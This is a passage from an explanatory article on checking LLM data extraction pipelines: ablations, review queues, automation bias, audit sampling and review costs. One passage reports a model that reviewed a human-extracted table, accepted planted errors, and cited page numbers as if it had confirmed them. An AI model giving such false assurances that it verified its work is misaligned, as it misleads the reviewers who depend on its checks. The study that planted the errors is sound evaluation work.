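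The software could instead flag a value only when it fails both checks. If the checks are independent, this wrongly flags only about two of the 900 correct values, but it catches only 49 of the 100 wrong ones, so 5.4% of the unflagged values are still wrong. That may suit a system that deletes flagged values automatically. If people review the flags, it is usually better to send them every value that fails either check.

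### Removing one stage at a time

*Extracting Events Like Code* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that extracts events in four stages. It writes example sentences for an event type, proposes words in the text that might signal one, turns the best candidate into a record written as program code, and verifies the record. If the record fails, the system tries up to three repairs before moving to the next candidate. An ablation is a run with one stage removed, which shows how much that stage contributes.

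The table gives F1 for arguments (details such as the time or place) on news text with GPT-4o. An argument counts as correct only if both its words and its role in the event are right.

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 36.8 |
| Without the check on the record's structure | 35.2 |
| Without explanations for the candidates | 33.9 |
| Without example sentences | 32.0 |
| Without the verification loop | 29.5 |

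Verification contributed the most, but probably because it let the system try again. When Guo and colleagues allowed only one candidate and one attempt, F1 was 29.1, about the same as without verification. (That setting may also have reduced the number of example sentences.)

The verification stage checks whether the signal word appears in the text and fits the event type, whether each value has the right data type, and whether the code runs. None of these checks would reject 12 May as the date of the flood. The news test was also small, with 71 events in 250 passages.

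Two ablations from 2026 also found large gains from verification. *CTI2TTP* (2026) describes a system that identifies attackers' techniques in reports on cyberattacks. Removing verification lowered its precision by 26.6 percentage points, more than removing any other stage did. Removing the stage that first splits a report into separate actions lowered recall from 95.5% to 76.3%.

Removing the stage that finds the relevant passage lowered recall by 18.3 points, partly because the verifier then rejected more valid answers. A check's false alarm rate therefore depends on what the earlier stages pass to it. In the flood example, a verifier that received only the sentence about missing people would reject the correct date.

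*The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) tested task-specific instructions and verification, separately and together, in a system that extracts eligibility criteria from clinical trial protocols. On 40 protocols, F1 was 65.4 with neither, 68.0 with the instructions alone, 73.1 with verification alone and 79.9 with both. Verification raised F1 by 7.7 points without the instructions and by 11.9 with them.

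Stages can also overlap in the failures they fix. *EMRB* (2026) tested models on analysing radio signals, a task only loosely related to extraction. A preliminary survey of the signal raised the average score by 11.6 points on its own, and verification on its own raised it by 13.0. Together they raised it by only 17.6, because many of the failures they fixed were the same. At one level of difficulty, adding verification to the survey lowered the score by 5.7 points, because the model used some of its limited steps to recheck answers that were already right.

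If two checks catch the same errors, removing either one changes little, so both can look useless. Developers therefore need to test each check alone and also test the full system without it.

Some published figures describe only the finished output. For example, reviewers found 82% of Groundsource's flood records usable, but this figure covers only records that passed all the filters. It doesn't show how many wrong records and how many correct ones each filter removed.

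In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction*, Schneider, Maitra and colleagues (2026) scored three models before and after they saw one another's answers. Correctness rose from 0.87 to 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.93 to 1.00 for ChatGPT-5, but fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Gemini also followed the instructions less well afterwards, scoring 0.60 instead of 1.00. The models extracted data from a single paper, and ChatGPT's initial 0.93 came from one error, so these changes may mean very little.

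### Follow-up questions that invite doubt

An influential early pipeline, ChatExtract, shows how much a follow-up check can remove and which errors it removes. Polak and Morgan (2023), in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, designed it to extract a material, a value and a unit from scientific papers:

1. The model decides whether a sentence contains the property of interest.
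2. If so, the software adds the paper's title and the preceding sentence.
3. If the passage contains a single value, the model extracts it directly, with the option of saying that something is missing.
4. If the passage contains several values, the model puts them in a table. It then answers yes-or-no questions about each entry, worded to suggest that the entry might be wrong. The software repeats the passage with every question.

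The test set had 179 values of bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. They came from 100 sentences, which the researchers mixed with 1,912 others that contained numbers but no bulk modulus. The table shows GPT-4's results, with counts estimated from the published precision and recall.

| | Precision | Recall | Correct values | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without follow-up questions | 42.7% | 98.9% | 177 | 238 |
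| With follow-up questions | 90.8% | 87.7% | 157 | 16 |

The questions removed about 93% of the wrong values and 11% of the correct ones. Almost all the wrong values came from sentences that didn't report a bulk modulus. In passages that did report one, precision was at least 99% without the questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that doubt can make a model withdraw a value that the text doesn't give. It provides little evidence about cases where the model must choose between two values in the text, such as the date of the meeting and the date of the flood.

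Asking the questions within one conversation also improved recall. When Polak and Morgan started a new conversation for each question with GPT-3.5, recall fell by 10.7 points to 54.7%, while precision hardly changed.

### When a later stage rejects too much

A check's flags can be wrong far more often than right, especially when few errors remain. Cafferata and colleagues used their geocoding agent to improve a set of about 8,200 toponyms that people had already corrected twice. The agent had to look up each name and flag any that didn't refer to a location. It flagged 1,534, but two annotators reviewed these and removed only 205 of them.

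About 87% of the flags were therefore false alarms, and the agent had flagged roughly one in six of the genuine toponyms. Deleting every flagged name automatically would have removed 1,329 correct entries along with the 205 wrong ones. The flags were still useful as a list of names for people to check, because they led to 205 corrections that two earlier rounds had missed.

Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (*EviSearch*, 2026) found the same problem in a system that fills 133 columns about each published prostate cancer treatment trial. One agent reads the whole publication, and another searches it for relevant pages. A third extracts the values itself, then sees the other two answers and chooses among them. A verifier then reads the cited page and works out its own answer before comparing it with the extracted one.

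In one version, the system kept a value only if the verifier reproduced it. Of the values this rule removed, 53% were correct. The verifier had often failed to find them on the page. The final version keeps values the verifier doesn't reproduce and marks them for review.

The complete system also scored slightly below one of its own parts:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One pass with the same model | 89.0% |
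| Agent that reads everything | 89.7% |
| Agent that searches | 92.3% |
| Complete system | 91.7% |
| Better of the two agents' answers in every cell | 93.2% |

The last row is an upper limit that no system could reach by choosing between the two agents, since that would require knowing which answer is better. The searching agent scored only 0.9 points below this limit, so even a perfect third agent that only chose between the two answers could have gained very little. The extra stages do give each value a page reference and indicate which cells to review, the main benefits that Ahuja and colleagues claim for them.

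A partly built pipeline can be misleading, as a study of a related task shows. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V2 to correct errors in automatic speech transcripts, adding the pipeline's stages one at a time.

| Stages | Characters wrong |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06% |
| Simple request to correct the text | 53.10% |
| + first ask whether there is an error | 8.19% |
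| + correct in small steps | 7.05% |
| + repeat until the model is confident | 4.89% |
| + verify the reasoning and format | 4.69% |

Every version was worse than leaving the transcript alone until the model could try repeatedly. The final verification rejected 347 of 1,915 proposed changes. Of the 1,568 it accepted, 383 corrected a wrong sentence and 98 made a correct sentence wrong. The complete pipeline used four times as much input text as the simple request.

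### Which values should people review?

Reviewers rarely have time to read every cell, so the software has to choose which ones they see. EviSearch sends them every cell on which its first two agents disagree and every value that the verifier didn't reproduce. These cells make up 15.6% of the table and contain 40% of its errors. About 27% of them contain errors, which implies that roughly 13% of the table's correct cells are also sent for review.

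Correcting all the errors in the queue would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%. Reviewing the same number of cells at random would raise it to 93.0%. These are calculations that assume perfect reviewers, not results from a trial with people.

Ahuja and colleagues also calculated the effect of reviewing every cell that both agents had left empty. That brings the total to 63.4% of the table and raises accuracy to 98.0%. The published figures therefore show where the lost accuracy was:

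| Cells | Share of table | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| In the review queue | 15.6% | 3.5 points |
| Left empty by both agents | 47.8% | 2.8 points |
| All others | 36.6% | 2.0 points |

The last group, values that both agents agreed on and the verifier reproduced, still lost about 5% of its possible score. Some of that loss came from incomplete answers, which receive partial credit. Both agents and the verifier use the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so they are likely to share mistakes, and a different model as verifier might have caught some of them.

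As the empty cells illustrate, people who review only the values in a record can't find what the model left out. Cafferata and colleagues make the same point about experts who review the locations a system has highlighted in humanitarian documents. An expert can easily dismiss a wrongly highlighted location but may never notice one that the system missed. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that models extracting data for meta-analyses had high precision but often omitted important information. It recommends setting the level of automation for each type of data according to its complexity and the risk from an error.

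Error rates by field can guide that choice. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study on the economics of health care, 25.4% of extracted cost data were incorrect, compared with 8.9% of patient characteristics. But 17.9% of patient characteristics were missing. A reviewer should therefore check the costs that the model returned and search the source paper for patient characteristics that it missed.

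A model used as a judge can also pick out the records that people should check. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to extract 3,942 experiments on breaking down a common plastic from 561 papers. A different model, GPT-OSS-120B, then compared each record with the full paper. It accepted 67.5% of the records as written, which leaves about 1,280 for a person to examine. Most of its proposed corrections were to quantities, where GPT-5.6 Luna had often mixed up related experiments in the same paper.

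The judge agreed with human reviewers on 85.7% of the 112 records that both checked. This sample was harder than average because it included every record on which the judge and a simpler matching program had disagreed. The 67.5% is only the share the judge accepted, and the accuracy of those records could be higher or lower.

Figures on how much work people can skip need similar care. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of about 7,000 field checks from 200 applications needed no human intervention. That figure includes obviously wrong results, such as those with a misplaced digit, on the assumption that the person using them would notice the error.

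### How reviewers treat a plausible answer

A reviewer who sees "California" beside a report about Santa Rosa may accept it without checking whether the report names a region. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) describes a way to reduce it. People extracted the data first, GPT-4 then compared their entries with the source, and a person settled any disagreement. This order keeps the model's answer from influencing the first reading, but it loses most of the time that automatic extraction could save.

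The largest trial of the usual order, model extraction followed by human verification, found no overall harm. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with human-only extraction in six ongoing systematic reviews, which covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items. The adjudicators didn't know which method had produced each answer.

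| | Model plus human reviewer | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Its small advantage in accuracy is probably real because the confidence intervals don't overlap, but the intervals for major errors do. Missed items were the most common error with both methods.

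These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out automation bias. Reviewers could have accepted many of the model's mistakes and still done as well as people who made mistakes of their own. The figures describe the data after review, so they don't show what share of the model's errors reviewers caught. A direct test would be to plant known errors among the extracted values and count how many the reviewers find.

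The trial used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but reviewers who rarely find a mistake may become less careful.

A smaller experiment had results consistent with the trial's. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* gave two medical researchers 360 extraction tasks each. With suggestions from a specialised model called LEADS, their accuracy rose from 80% to 85% and their average time per task fell from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds. The participants reported that the suggestions contained errors but helped them find the relevant part of a paper quickly. With only two participants, the size of the gain is very uncertain.

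*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for a larger comparison, using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 trials in children's medicine. The researchers will also give the model some of its own correct and incorrect extractions and ask it to find the errors. One weakness of the main comparison is that nobody will check the values on which the two methods agree. If the human-only and assisted teams both take the same wrong date from a paper, the error won't count against either.

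### Can a model replace the second human reader?

Systematic reviews often have two people extract the same data independently, and a model could replace one of them. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o 22 questions about each of 11 papers on exercise and falls. They did this in two separate sessions and compared the 484 answers with data that two people had agreed on.

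The answers were correct or satisfactory in 92.4% of cases and false in 5.2%. False answers were more common when the paper didn't report the information. The two sessions also agreed much less often on these unreported items (77.2%, compared with 98.2% for reported ones). The model took 3.5 hours, while the human readers took about 25 to 30.

The title's conclusion rests on a threshold that the researchers chose in advance. A model would qualify as a second reader if it gave at least 80% correct answers and fewer than 10% false ones. They didn't test one person paired with ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show how many human errors the model would expose by being right where the person is wrong.

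*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) tested this by planting errors in data that people had extracted from ten sources, then asking a model to review the table. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and accepted all seven wrong objectives. It also missed every swapped row and column, which affected 40 cells, and noticed only one of four unrelated pieces of text. It cited page numbers for many of the wrong entries, as if it had confirmed them.

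Jensen and colleagues had the model answer from the paper alone, whereas the researchers in the other study showed it a completed table. The difference in results suggests that a model is more useful as a second reader if it extracts the data without seeing the person's entries, and a program then compares the two. However, the studies used different papers and prompts, so the difference may have other explanations. The swapped rows show that a table can pass a superficial check when every value in it is real but belongs to another source.

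### Auditing the values that passed

People who review only flagged values never see the errors that the checks missed. In the example with the weaker second check, they would find 76 wrong values among the flagged ones but have no way of knowing that 24 remained. To estimate how many errors remain, someone has to check a random sample of the accepted values against the source.

Suppose the reviewers sample 300 of the 836 accepted values and find nine wrong. The estimated residual error is 3%, or about 25 of the 836 values. They can then estimate the combined catch rate of the two checks as 76/(76 + 25), or about 75%.

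A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a share p of the accepted values are wrong, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. An error rate higher than this would have produced at least one error in the sample more than 95% of the time.

| Values checked, none wrong | True error rate could still be about |
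|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Small audits are therefore weak evidence. In a large table, a random sample of 50 would contain no errors 58% of the time if the residual error were 1.1%, and 23% of the time if it were 2.9%. A clean sample of that size can't show which of the two options for the second check a system uses.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports this uncertainty openly for a system that checks AI-written clinical notes for omissions. Human checkers found that the quoted passage supported the extracted fact in all ten cases they examined, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 72.2 to 100%. (For samples this small, 3/n slightly overstates the possible error.)

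*A General Pipeline for Digesting Scientific Literature* (2026) reports an audit of ten records about superconducting devices, in which all 40 supported values and all 59 nulls were correct. With no errors in 99 entries, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. But values and nulls can go wrong in different ways, and for the 40 values alone, the rate could be as high as 7.5%.

Even those limits hold only if the values are independent and randomly sampled. The researchers chose the ten papers to cover different types of publication rather than at random, and values from one paper often go wrong together. For example, if a model attaches one sample's measurements to another, several fields will be wrong at once. It is therefore better to check one value from each of 300 documents than 300 values from ten. Showing that each of five fields has an error rate below 1% would take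 about 1,500 values, even if all of them were correct, because each field needs its own sample of about 300.

Automation bias can affect an audit too. An auditor who reads the source and fills in the field before seeing the extracted value is less likely to accept a wrong value just because it looks reasonable.

### What checking costs

Human time is usually the main resource used. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that extraction with human review took just under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than human extraction. The model took 26.6 seconds, so people's work accounted for nearly all of the 14 minutes. EviSearch processes a publication in about five minutes on a commercial service, and nobody has to wait at the screen while it runs. Another automatic check can be very cheap, as with the $3 support check on climate papers,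 but somebody still has to deal with what it flags.

Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to check each of the 1,000 values in the example. The table shows how long it takes to find one wrong value in each group.

| Values to review | Number | Wrong values found | Minutes per wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first check | 115 | 70 | 1.6 |
| Flagged by a second check that catches 70% | 64 | 21 | 3.0 |
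| Flagged by a second check that catches 20% | 49 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Accepted by both checks (70% case) | 821 | 9 | 91 |

Whether eight minutes is too long to spend on one error depends on how much harm the error would do. The time would be worth spending on a wrong drug dose, but if the error is in a flood map that can tolerate some wrong entries, the reviewer could use the time better elsewhere. Reading all the accepted values to correct them would take 91 minutes per error, which would rarely be worthwhile, so the purpose of an audit is to measure how many errors remain.

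Reviewers can also save later work by improving the field definitions. For EviSearch, one researcher reviewed the automatically drafted definitions in three rounds, without seeing the reference answers, and added notes on how to find and interpret the data. Accuracy rose from 89.9% to 91.7%. That is about half the gain from correcting the whole review queue, but a better definition also applies to every document the system reads later. For the flood table, a clear rule for the region field would spare reviewers from correcting "California" in report after report.
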